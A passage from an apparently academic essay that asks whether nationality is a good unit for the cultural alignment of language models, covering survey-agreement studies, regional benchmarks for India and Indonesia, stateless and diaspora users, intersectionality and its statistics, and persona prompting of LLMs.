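The results also depend on who is included in each average. A town contains both lawyers and construction workers, so an average for the town doesn't show how they differ. Taras and colleagues' samples often covered a single occupation, so differences between occupations remain in their averages. That may be why country explained only about a fifth of the variance among those averages. However, their samples came from hundreds of unrelated studies, and comparing students in one country with managers in another can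 easily confuse the effects of occupation and nationality. The two sides disagree less about ethnicity than they seem to, since Desmet and colleagues also found that ethnicity explains much less than country.

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, attribute part of the disagreement to two research traditions with different goals. Researchers in one study how culture shapes the psychology of individuals, while those in the other, which Hofstede pioneered, compare societies. Language technology researchers have taken their data mostly from the second tradition, but apply them to individuals. A government can reasonably use averages to check whether a model's answers resemble those of its citizens as a whole, but a chatbot responds to one user at a time. In the example, a perfect questionnaire would raise the share of individuals'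 values explained by country from 10% to 18%, and averaging over other people would not raise it to 92% for a single user.

### Country and agreement with language models

Until recently, most studies comparing language models with survey respondents in several countries grouped the respondents by country alone, even though the surveys had also recorded their age, income and religion. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) considered both country and these other characteristics. Their data came from the 2023–2024 wave of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose 47 questions about values and opinions, on subjects from trust in other people to climate change and the rights of gay couples.

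They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each and always in English, and took each model's most frequent answer. They left out eight items that at least one model had refused every time. Then they scored how closely each respondent agreed with each model:

agreement on one question = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

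If a respondent's answer is 2 on a five-point scale and the model's is 4, their agreement is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A respondent's overall score for a model is the average agreement over all the questions.

Average agreement ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, depending on the model. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with a gap of 0.09 between them. Among the 15 socio-demographic variables, the widest gap was only 0.051, between religious denominations, and men and women differed by less than 0.01. People with more education and more money tended to agree with the models more.

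Gaps between group averages do not show how well a label predicts individuals, so Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict each person's agreement score. They fitted their statistical models on nine-tenths of the respondents and tested them on the rest. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in agreement for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight language models. These figures are in effect between-country shares of the variance in agreement rather than in values. "Explained" means only that country helps to predict the score, whether or not living there produces it.

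The 15 socio-demographic variables together, including education, income, occupation, religion and generation, explained about as much as country alone, or somewhat less. Missing data may have slightly reduced what the variables explained, since about a fifth of respondents had no recorded income and a similar number had no recorded time online. When Wightman and colleagues combined country with all 15 variables, they explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variance, depending on the model, well above what either explained separately. This is evidence against the idea that other categories add almost nothing to nationality, at least for this outcome.

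Countries also differ in who lives in them. If Sweden had more graduates and fewer religious people than Bulgaria, differences in values between the two countries might reflect education and religion rather than nationality. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people. They estimated how likely a person with given characteristics was to live in a given country, and gave more weight to people whose characteristics were rare in their own country but common in the survey as a whole.

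Reweighting barely shrank the country differences. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by between 1% and 15%, depending on the model; for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The reweighting did not fully balance religious denomination, so religion could account for a little more of the gap than these figures show, and there may be relevant differences that the survey did not record. Still, the result contradicts the simplest alternative explanation, that country matters only because populations differ in make-up.

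The choice of questions made a larger difference. Twenty-one of the 47 come from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures what psychologists call basic values by describing a person ("It is important to her to be rich") and asking respondents how much that person is like them. The rest are about public matters, such as whether European unification has gone too far. When Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 portraits, country explained much less for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and for both versions of Mistral Medium 3.5. It also explained less relative to the socio-demographic variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception, as country still explained far more than those variables did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the questions about public matters may pick up a country's political climate and media, which its inhabitants share even when their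 basic values differ. Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries broadly agree on values fits this explanation.

These percentages measure how much nationality explains people's agreement with a model, not how much it explains their values. Country explained nearly four times as much for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Mistral Large, even though only the models' answers differed and the respondents' answers were the same. Mistral Large tends to choose the middle of the scale, so agreement with it depends more on how extreme people's answers are than on which side they take. If a model answers 3 out of 5 on whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt, a Swede who strongly agrees and a Bulgarian who strongly disagrees both score 0.6.

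## Whom does a country label misplace?

A country label describes many individuals poorly, and for some groups this is predictable. People from one region or ethnic group may differ from the national average. Some communities span several countries, migrants often have ties to two, and stateless people have no nationality to record.

Social scientists noticed these cases long before language models existed. In *Beyond "Culture"* (1992), the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson objected to picturing the world as a school atlas, with one culture inside each border. That picture doesn't fit people who live on borders, people who cross them, or neighbours who differ from one another. Gupta and Ferguson also thought the problem extended beyond these cases. If trade and conquest have always connected places, researchers have to explain how a separate "Indian culture" came about rather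 than assume it.

In *Methodological Nationalism and Beyond*, Andreas Wimmer and Nina Glick Schiller (2002) analysed methodological nationalism, the assumption that the nation-state is the natural unit for studying society. Researchers who make this assumption treat national borders as the limits of a society without asking why, so migrants look like exceptions to a rule that people stay put. Borders can still matter. Schools, broadcasters and laws mostly stop at them, which may partly explain why regions of the same country tend to have similar values.

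### Groups that differ from the national average

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called INDICA to test how far one label fits all of India. The researchers asked five people from each of five regions the same 611 open-ended questions about everyday life, such as what people usually give to new parents. They recorded an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants agreed. This produced 1,630 regional answers covering 515 of the questions. Some answers differ greatly between regions. When asked which game goes with the harvest festival, participants in the south named jallikattu, a contest with bulls, while those in central India named kite flying.

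Madhusudan and colleagues report that all five regions of India agreed on only 39.4% of questions, and conclude that everyday culture there is regional, not national. But that figure is 52 of the 132 questions that every region had an answer to, and unanimity gets harder to reach with every region added. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both had answered, even though the matching was strict enough to count "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different. So an answer from one region was wrong for another about a third of the time, which is a lot, but far less than if India had no national culture at all. All five regions agreed on 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport, but on only 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals.

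Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the questions with the region named. Between 13% and 21% of their answers were fully correct, at most 18% were plainly wrong, and the rest were partly right. The researchers looked at 100 partly right answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the fault in 89 of them was that the model had added too much.

In the more telling test, which didn't specify a region, the models answered 79 questions where regions differed. They had to choose among the regional answers without knowing which region each came from. All eight models chose answers from central India 25% to 46% more often than expected, and answers from northern India 14% to 32% more often. Most chose answers from the west and east less often than expected. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text and of Bollywood in the country's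 image.

A country label also hides differences between Indonesia's provinces. For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) recruited two residents from each of eleven provinces to write short scenarios with three possible endings, only one of them right for the province. In one scenario, a groom wears traditional Acehnese dress, and the model must choose which of three blades he wears at his waist. The dataset has 2,429 items, about three-quarters of them specific to a province. Koto and colleagues report that local people scored 100%, but this is largely because they had discarded every item that the second resident got wrong.

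GPT-4, a model from 2023, chose the right ending 69.1% of the time with no location given, 71.8% when the prompt mentioned Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. On items specific to a province, it scored 89.4% for Bali and 63.4% for East Java. Koto and colleagues suspect that tourism has led to a lot of text about Bali on the web. *SANSKRITI* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about Indian culture, found a similar pattern. Models did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra and badly on Bihar, Jharkhand and several north-eastern states. They tended to do better on states with internationally known cities.

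Other benchmarks start from a people rather than a territory. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) used indigenous sources to build a test about the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest peoples, and had native speakers check it. Most of the models they tested lacked cultural knowledge even when prompted in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made the language of their answers worse. Better Igbo would therefore not fix the lack of cultural knowledge, which also affects Igbo users who write in English.

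Even studies of small communities can easily fall back on larger units. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) tests models on small Indian communities, including the Kotas of the Nilgiri hills. To see whether a local language helped, the researchers had a native speaker translate the Kota case into Tamil, the language of the state, although the Kotas have their own language.

### Communities that cross borders

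Many peoples of mainland Southeast Asia live on both sides of a border. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) compared how models describe these peoples when asked direct factual questions and when asked for an open-ended narrative. They call it "identity ossification" when a model turns a fluid, cross-border identity into a single national one. Models often did this even when they had answered the factual question correctly, though the rate varied with the model and the language of the question.

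The Hmong live in China, Vietnam, Laos and Thailand. A model might list all four countries when asked and still describe Hmong life as the life of a Vietnamese minority. Setting one story in Vietnam is fine, since a story has to happen somewhere, but it is a mistake to present the Hmong as a Vietnamese people or to set every story there. Benchmarks that consist of factual questions would not detect this mistake.

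A community can also cross borders without sharing any ancestry. Jirai, Japanese for "landmine", is an online subculture that began in Japan in the early 2020s and spread to Chinese speakers. Its members post about psychological distress, including eating disorders, self-harm and drug overdoses, partly in coded language. Xiao, He and colleagues (2025) collected 10,419 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and 5,000 from Japanese users of X for *JiraiBench*. Annotators marked which of the three behaviours each post mentioned and, for each, whether the writer meant themselves or someone else. The benchmark tests models on the same task.

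Xiao and colleagues highlight the surprising result that models handled Chinese posts better when the instructions were in Japanese. They suggest that Japanese instructions draw on the subculture's origins, and that cultural closeness can matter more than a shared language. Their figures only weakly support this. Without worked examples in the prompt, Japanese instructions helped two models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Qwen's score for eating disorders rose from 0.47 to 0.54 on a scale up to 1, but Llama's for self-harm rose only from 0.323 to 0.324. DeepSeek-v3 did better with Chinese instructions on all three behaviours, and so did a version of Qwen that the team had trained on Chinese posts. When the prompt included two examples, Chinese instructions gave better results in five of the six comparisons.

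About 15% of the community's Chinese posts described the writer's own disordered eating, compared with 3% of its Japanese posts. Different platforms and search terms could explain that gap, but a transnational label isn't enough reason to assume that country is irrelevant.

White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, ran a much larger test using religion, with World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. They measured the distance between groups with an index that biologists developed to compare populations. It works much like the between-country share but can be used for any two groups.

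People with the same religion and similar commitment to it were more alike than people who differed in these respects, both within and across countries. This held after White and colleagues removed questions about religion, and after they controlled for demographics and for geographic and linguistic distance. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled one another. LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* (2021) reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people in many respects, while Hindus and Druze differed from them much more.

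In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study, Norenzayan describes the cultural differences between countries as "much larger" than those between religions. *A New Way to Look at the Data* supports that ranking. It compared people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination, and found that the answers of any two groups overlapped by 93% on average, with the least overlap between countries.

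The two labels also partly overlap, because religion is one of the things on which countries differ most. According to *Religion and global cultural diversity*, the importance people attach to religion varies between countries five to ten times as much as the importance they attach to family, politics or work. Replacing country labels with religious ones would therefore lose more information than it gained. For the nurse who posts about Ramadan, a model would do best to consider both Singapore and Islam.

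### People with ties to more than one country

The rules for choosing participants often leave migrants out of the data. INDICA required participants representing an Indian region to have lived there for most of their lives. *IndoCulture* required at least ten years in the province. Suppose a woman of 33 grew up in one province and moved to another at 21. She could represent either province under *IndoCulture*'s rule, but only the first under INDICA's. Both rules are sensible ways to find people with local knowledge, but neither accounts for what she knows about living between two places.

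Nationality raises the same problem for people who cross a national border, as when *CulturalTeaming* classified "Chinese-American" as Chinese and "Greek American" as American. Researchers seem to have built few benchmarks, if any, for diaspora or bicultural users. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of how to align models with cultural values, is a modest step in that direction. Its questionnaire has one item for the culture participants identify with most and another for the culture their family identifies with most.

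The nurse could answer "Singaporean" for herself and "Malaysian" for her family, and a researcher could then check whether a model works as well for people with mixed answers as for everyone else. But almost all the options are national cultures and she can choose only one per item, so the data won't show whether she feels equally at home in both countries, or more Tamil than Singaporean or Malaysian.

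### People without a nationality

International law defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from western Myanmar, are among the best-known examples. Myanmar denies most of them citizenship, and hundreds of thousands now live in camps in Bangladesh, which doesn't grant them citizenship either. A dataset of nationalities would have no valid entry for them, and one that used birthplace or residence instead would label them with a state that doesn't recognize them as citizens.

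In *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri raise this objection in robotics, where researchers often recruit people of several nationalities and attribute any difference in their reactions to culture. They point out that these differences could equally come from a country's economy or politics. They also argue that equating culture with nationality excludes stateless people and refugees by definition, so that future robots would serve "an already privileged few".

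This argument is not based on measurement, and it is strictly true only of stateless people, because most refugees do have a nationality. A Syrian refugee in Germany is usually still a Syrian national, so a nationality label would place her under the country she fled. Letting people name their own culture, as *CulturalTeaming* did, would at least let a Rohingya participant write "Rohingya", but this would help only if nobody later sorted the answer under Myanmar.

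### Would smaller units help?

Sorting Indian culture by state is more precise than using one label for the whole country, but a state may also be too varied for one label. *DIWALI* (2025) sorts Indian cultural items by 36 states and union territories and by 17 facets, such as textiles, festivals and food. Uttar Pradesh alone has more people than Brazil, and they may be no more alike than Brazilians are.

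INDICA's data suggest that regions are far from uniform. In 1,425 of the 3,055 combinations of region and question (five regions, 611 questions), or 47%, fewer than four of the five participants agreed. Some of these cases must be due to the tiny samples. If 70% of a region's people do the same thing, at least four of five random participants will agree on it only 53% of the time, but if 95% do, that rises to 98%. So unless many of the questions were confusing, people within a region often do things differently. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their "South India" combines several states with distinct languages, cuisines and festivals.

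*IndoCulture* has the same weakness at a smaller scale. It treats Papua as one unit, although Indonesia has divided it into six provinces. In one of its Papuan items, a pregnant Korowai woman withdraws to the forest because of a belief that evil spirits attack pregnant women. The Korowai number a few thousand and are one of hundreds of groups in Papua. The item names the Korowai, but a model that learned the answer as a fact about Papua would be wrong about nearly everyone there.

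Governments draw provincial borders too, so a researcher who switches from countries to provinces without asking why those borders matter repeats the habit that Wimmer and Glick Schiller criticised. Koto and colleagues kept Papua whole because most of its provinces were new. If they had followed the official map, the labels would have changed for people who had never moved.

Regions can still be a useful division. Naming the province improved GPT-4's answers by 4 points more than naming the country did. There is also some evidence that regional divisions have wider consequences than others. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* applied the same distance index as the study of religion to groups within 95 countries. Larger distances between regions were associated with more corruption, weaker democracy and a greater risk of civil conflict, while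 distances between ethnic, religious or economic groups mostly weren't associated with such problems. These are correlations, and Desmet and colleagues had linked conflict to the overlap between ethnicity and values, so the question isn't settled.

Dividing a country more finely quickly increases the amount of data a survey needs. Madhusudan and colleagues collected 15,275 answers from 25 participants for the INDICA survey. Repeating it for all 36 states and territories would take 180 participants and about 110,000 answers, and each state would still have only five participants. Even then, the survey would have no category for a community with only a few members in each state, such as nurses who fast while working night shifts.

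## What changes when identities intersect?

Combining categories is an alternative to dividing a country into ever smaller regions. The nurse in Singapore belongs to several groups at once, and a language model that serves each group well on average could still serve her badly. Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in an article about employment law, whose main example is layoffs at a car factory.

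### The case against General Motors

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors laid off about a quarter of the workers at its assembly plant in St. Louis, starting with the most recently hired. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (8th Cir. 1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 employees were Black women, while Black women made up nearly 22% of the metropolitan area's population. The layoffs included every Black woman in a production job.

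Five of these women sued the company and the union on behalf of Black women as a group. They argued that a seniority rule prolonged the effects of the company's earlier refusal to hire them. The trial court considered sex and race separately. It rejected the claim of sex discrimination, partly because General Motors had hired women for years, though those women were white and worked in the department that made car seats. The court thought the claim of race discrimination might succeed but wanted to merge it with another race case against the company, although the plaintiffs objected that their case was not purely about race. It would not let them combine the sex and race claims, which it said would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended. It also worried about having to protect a new group for every combination of traits such as race and sex.

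Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that this reasoning makes Black men the standard victims of race discrimination and white women the standard victims of sex discrimination. The law then protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of either group. A white woman who sues over sex discrimination need not mention her race, because it did not contribute to the harm, so her claim looks general while a Black woman's looks like a special case. Crenshaw also pointed out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" usually complain about race and sex together, and she found no court that had rejected their claims for combining the two.

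The Eighth Circuit did not entirely accept the trial court's reasoning but upheld part of the result on other grounds. Later courts were more receptive. Mayeri (2015), in *Intersectionality and Title VII*, quotes a 1980 ruling that discrimination against Black women can exist even where Black men and white women face none, and reports that by the mid-1990s most courts no longer rejected such claims out of hand. Still, one study that Mayeri cites found that plaintiffs who allege more than one kind of discrimination were half as likely to win as other plaintiffs, though people with weak evidence may also be more inclined to list several grounds.

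### Two employers with the same rate for Black women

Statisticians usually translate the idea into an equation:

outcome = overall average + effect of A + effect of B + interaction

The effect of identity A is the difference between group A's average and the overall average, and likewise for B. The interaction is what remains of the effect of holding both identities after subtracting their separate effects. If the interaction is zero, the identities show additive composition, meaning that the effect of holding both is the sum of their separate effects.

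Suppose two employers each receive equal numbers of applications from four groups and hire at these rates:

| Group | Additive employer | Checkerboard employer |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30% | 30% |
| Black men | 50% | 70% |
| White women | 50% | 70% |
| White men | 70% | 30% |
| All Black applicants | 40% | 50% |
| All white applicants | 60% | 50% |
| All women | 40% | 50% |
| All men | 60% | 50% |

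At the additive employer, being Black lowers the rate by 10 points from the average of 50%, and being a woman lowers it by another 10, so the rate for Black women is 30%, with no interaction effect. At the checkerboard employer, neither race nor sex has an effect on its own, but their interaction lowers the rate for Black women by 20 points, also to 30%. An auditor who compared the races and then the sexes would find nothing wrong with the checkerboard employer.

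Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use a more extreme version, in which a program accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. They call the general problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Checking every conceivable subgroup is no solution, because any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore check only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and sex. One of their measures multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and everyone's:

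violation = share of population × gap in acceptance rate

For Black women at the checkerboard employer, this is 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. The weighting keeps a chance result in a tiny group from producing a high score, but it also makes small minorities easy to overlook. An employer with an overall rate of 50% could reject every member of a group that made up 1% of applicants and score only 0.005.

Finding the worst-treated group among very many is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method can be expected to work in every case, though ordinary machine-learning techniques often work in practice. They used such techniques to train a program on crime data with 18 protected attributes, and its false-positive rates were roughly equal across a very large family of groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that programs adjusted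 with common fairness methods often pass tests on one attribute at a time but still treat intersectional subgroups quite differently.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose an employer hires 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. Each disadvantage halves the rate, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. In percentage points, the separate effects predict a rate of 7.5% for Black women, so the actual 10% leaves an interaction of +2.5 points. This interaction is positive even though Black women are hired at the lowest rate, so the sign of an interaction is a poor guide to which group is worst off.

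### Too few people in each combination

The number of possible identity combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. A survey that records seven attributes with 4, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and 6 possible values has 21,600 combinations. A national survey of 2,000 people would have no respondents in more than 90% of them. The European Social Survey sample that Wightman and colleagues used is much larger, but adding its 30 countries as an eighth attribute would give 648,000 combinations, or about 13 for every respondent.

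Combining just two attributes can leave too few survey respondents to measure a group's opinions precisely. A single wave of a major American survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, according to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026). If half of a random sample of thirty agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Interactions are even harder to estimate because they are differences between differences, such as the gap between the sexes among Black people minus the gap among white people. With four equal groups, the standard error of this interaction is twice that of the overall gap between the sexes, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many people.

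A plaintiff whom Crenshaw discusses also lost because of a small sample. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she could not rely on the figures for all women or all Black employees. That left the figures for Black women alone, who were two promotions to supervisor short of the number predicted by their share of the workforce. The appeals court did not accept so small a shortfall as evidence of discrimination.

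### A multilevel remedy

Epidemiologists face the same shortage when they study health, and have developed a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) explains the method using invented data on the blood sugar of 33,000 people, sorted by sex, race, education, income and age into 384 combinations called strata.

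In the first step, the model treats the strata as random effects. It assumes that the averages of the 384 strata follow a bell curve around an overall average, rather than being unrelated, and estimates the curve's width. This gives the share of all variation that lies between strata, the equivalent of the between-country share with strata in place of countries. In the example, the variance is 9.33 between strata and 90.26 within them, so 9.4% of the variation lies between strata.

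The model also pulls each stratum's average towards the overall one, and pulls harder when the stratum has few members. This is called shrinkage:

estimate = R × stratum's own average + (1 − R) × overall average

R = between-stratum variance ÷ (between-stratum variance + within-stratum variance ÷ number of people in the stratum)

The overall average in the example is 40.8. If ten people in a stratum average 50, R is 0.51 and the model estimates 45.5 for their stratum. If a hundred people average 50, R is 0.91 and the estimate is 49.2.

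In the second step, the analyst adds the separate effects of sex, race and the other attributes to the model. Any remaining variance between strata is the part that the sum of these effects doesn't explain. In the example, the variance between strata falls from 9.33 to 0.80, so interactions account for about 9% of the original variance.

The model now shrinks each stratum's estimate towards what the separate effects predict. If the ten people in a stratum average 5 units above that prediction, R is only 0.08 and the estimated interaction is 0.4. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for small strata are conservative. This is a sensible precaution against noise, but it makes a real interaction hardest to detect in the smallest minorities, who are often the people an intersectional study is meant to find.

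In *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism*, Lam, Koay and colleagues (2025) analysed a British survey in which 14,043 people said whether they had ever experienced racism. They grouped respondents by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were UK nationals, first with 21 ethnic categories and then with five. Differences between the groups accounted for about 26% of the variation in both cases. After they added the separate effects of each characteristic to the model, that share fell to 2.4% with 21 categories but only to 7.6% with five.

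Lam and colleagues suggest that the broad categories exaggerated the interactions. For example, if Black Caribbean respondents were younger than other Black respondents and had experienced more racism, an analysis that merged them all as "Black" would show an apparent interaction between being young and being Black. Country labels are also broad and could produce the same error. An apparent interaction between being Indian and being young might arise because the younger people in the sample lived in a different region from the older ones.

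Respondents who were not UK nationals reported less racism overall. Lam and colleagues attribute this mainly to white people from outside Britain and Ireland, and say it did not extend to every ethnic group. In their model, the estimated rate of reported racism among young Black Caribbean women was 96.5% for UK nationals and 91.6% for others. For white men aged 31 to 45 from "other" backgrounds, the estimates were 64.8% and 52.2%. The gap is wider for the men in percentage points but wider for the women in odds (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), which the model uses. Not being a UK national multiplies the odds by 0.40 for the women and 0.59 for the men. Only six of the young Black Caribbean women were not UK nationals, and their estimate of 91.6% is exactly what the separate effects predict, so the survey provides almost no evidence of how nationality and ethnicity combine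 for them.

### Who finds a chatbot unsafe?

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar model to judgements of AI output. In the study, 252 people in the United States and India rated 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one, the human proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 raters known to be Black, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 known to be white.

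The model accounted for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse. The researchers chose which interactions to include (race with gender, age, education and the phase of data collection) rather than treating every combination as a stratum, so the model is not MAIHDA in the strict sense. Apart from a small mixed group labelled "Other", neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination of the two did. South Asian women were considerably more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. A single category for Asian women would have averaged the two groups and might have shown no effect.

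Those differences are large, but the interactions explained little of the overall variation in ratings. The attributes and the phase together accounted for 28.1% of it, and adding the interactions raised this to 29.7%. This can happen because a strong effect in a small group barely changes the total. The small groups are also a reason for caution. There were only 24 East Asian raters across all genders, and having each of them rate many conversations doesn't add people to the sample. The model also has no term for country, so effects attributed to being South Asian may partly reflect living in India. A separate problem is that raters may not be able to speak for their groups at all.

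### Stereotypes that belong to a combination

Evidence on stereotypes depends less on averages, because researchers can compare the content of stereotypes. In 2013 the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau asked 627 American undergraduates to each list ten attributes that their culture associates with one of 17 groups. The groups were men, women, five ethnic groups such as Latinos and Middle Eastern Americans, and the men and women of each ethnic group. The lists for combinations of ethnicity and gender included attributes that were on neither the ethnic group's list nor the gender's. With only about 37 students per group, some of these differences must have been due to chance, but adding the stereotypes of an ethnic group and a gender together would not have reproduced the stereotype of the combination.

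Ghavami and Peplau also found that stereotypes of an ethnic group were generally closer to stereotypes of its men than of its women, which is similar to Crenshaw's complaint about the courts. If the same is true of nationalities, a model that relies on a stereotype of "Malaysians" will tend to describe Malaysian men, and its description will fit the nurse less well than her brother.

Tessa Charlesworth and colleagues looked for such patterns in text in 2024. They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. For each character trait on a long list, they measured whether it was closer to words for men or women and to words for white or Black people, then assigned it to the matching combination. White men got 59% of the traits and Black women 5%. Combinations that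 included being rich got more positive traits. The results describe English internet text from before the current generation of language models. Because the procedure scores gender and race separately before combining them, it is better suited to showing which groups dominate a text than to finding traits specific to Black women, like those the students listed.

### Is intersectionality a claim about interactions?

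Most of the interactions above are small compared with the separate effects. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* also attributes only 14% of the variation between strata to interactions, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opinions of American subgroups to be nearly additive. These results don't necessarily mean that intersectionality is mostly wrong.

Many proponents of intersectionality would reply that it was never a theory about statistical interaction terms. In a 2023 review of 30 papers on AI fairness, Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to comparing scores across demographic subgroups. The papers seldom discussed their own social context, and the ones that mentioned power mostly discussed power within the process of building AI. The General Motors case supports this criticism. The appeals court described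 the facts as largely undisputed, and everybody knew roughly how few Black women the plant had employed. A more detailed count would have done little to help the plaintiffs, because the trial court refused to recognise Black women as a distinct group.

Crenshaw's legal argument doesn't depend on an interaction between race and sex either. At the additive employer in the table, the hiring rates of Black women and white men differ by 40 points. A court that let Black women sue over race or over sex, but not both together, would compare all Black applicants with all white applicants, or all women with all men, and find a gap of only 20 points.

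Evans and colleagues largely agree with the critics. They distinguish what people are exposed to from its effect on a measured outcome. Black women might face a kind of harassment that nobody else does, yet their blood sugar could still be no higher than the separate effects of race and gender predict. A missing interaction therefore "neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences". They suggest treating intersectionality as a framework for asking questions rather than a theory to test, and warn against reducing it to a search for interactions. Not all statisticians accept their method, MAIHDA. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues questioned what its results reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and that Evans's group called the concerns unfounded.

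If, as this defence holds, a small interaction can't count against intersectionality, then a large one can't count in its favour, and researchers who present large interactions as confirmation are claiming too much. Crenshaw wrote that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". That statement fits these results poorly as a prediction about measured outcomes in general, but it describes well what the plaintiffs lost by having to choose one claim.

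The size of the interaction affects whose responses a developer needs when building or testing a language model. If the effects of nationality, religion and gender on some outcome add up, the developer can estimate how the model will do for Malaysian Muslim women from tests on Malaysians, Muslims and women. If they don't, the developer needs responses from Malaysian Muslim women themselves.

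## Do language models combine the identities they are given?

A developer who needs answers from Malaysian Muslim women can recruit some or, more cheaply, ask a language model to answer as one, which is called persona prompting. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sampled 47 papers and found three common formats. Some prompts address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some ask it to think of such a person, and some stage an interview in which the person has already stated her gender and ethnicity.

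Language models are given identities mainly to simulate survey respondents. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated answers followed the real patterns with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. Companies now sell simulated respondents to market researchers. They seem most useful for studying small groups, because a model can simulate a thousand Black Republicans, while a survey wave has about thirty. But the simulated answers are useful only if the model takes both race and party into account.

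### A contest between one identity and two

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether language models combine the identities they are given. They used 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, from 2017 to 2021, and defined groups by one, two or three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. For every group with at least 20 respondents, they calculated the distribution of real answers to each question. They then asked eight models to divide 1,000 imaginary members of the group among the possible answers. Including repeats and variations, this produced 21 million simulated distributions.

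The analysis uses two kinds of difference vector, each a list with one number per possible answer:

group difference = group's real answers − population's real answers

model error = group's simulated answers − group's real answers

One question asked how much people worried about paying bills. In the whole population, 34% worried a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people earning $100,000 or more, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. The differences are −22, +3 and +19 percentage points, so 22% of high earners would have to change their answers to match the population. GPT-4o-mini's simulated high earners differed from the population in the right direction, but the difference was two and a half times too large. On a question about job worries, the model gave simulated Hispanic respondents the same answers as the average American, although the real answers differed by 23 points.

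Rennard and Xypolopoulos examined a model's errors to find out which identities it had used. Suppose a model's error is (+10, −10, 0) for Black respondents and (0, +10, −10) for Republicans. If it uses both identities for Black Republicans, it should combine the two errors, giving an error in the direction of their sum, (+10, 0, −10). If it uses only party, it should repeat the Republican error. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. An actual error of (+2, +8, −10) would have a similarity of 0.65 to the sum and 0.98 to the Republican error, so party alone would be the better match.

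The better of the two single identities won 78.4% of these comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and between 75.3% and 81.2% for the other seven models. Those seven include the two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose results cover only two waves.

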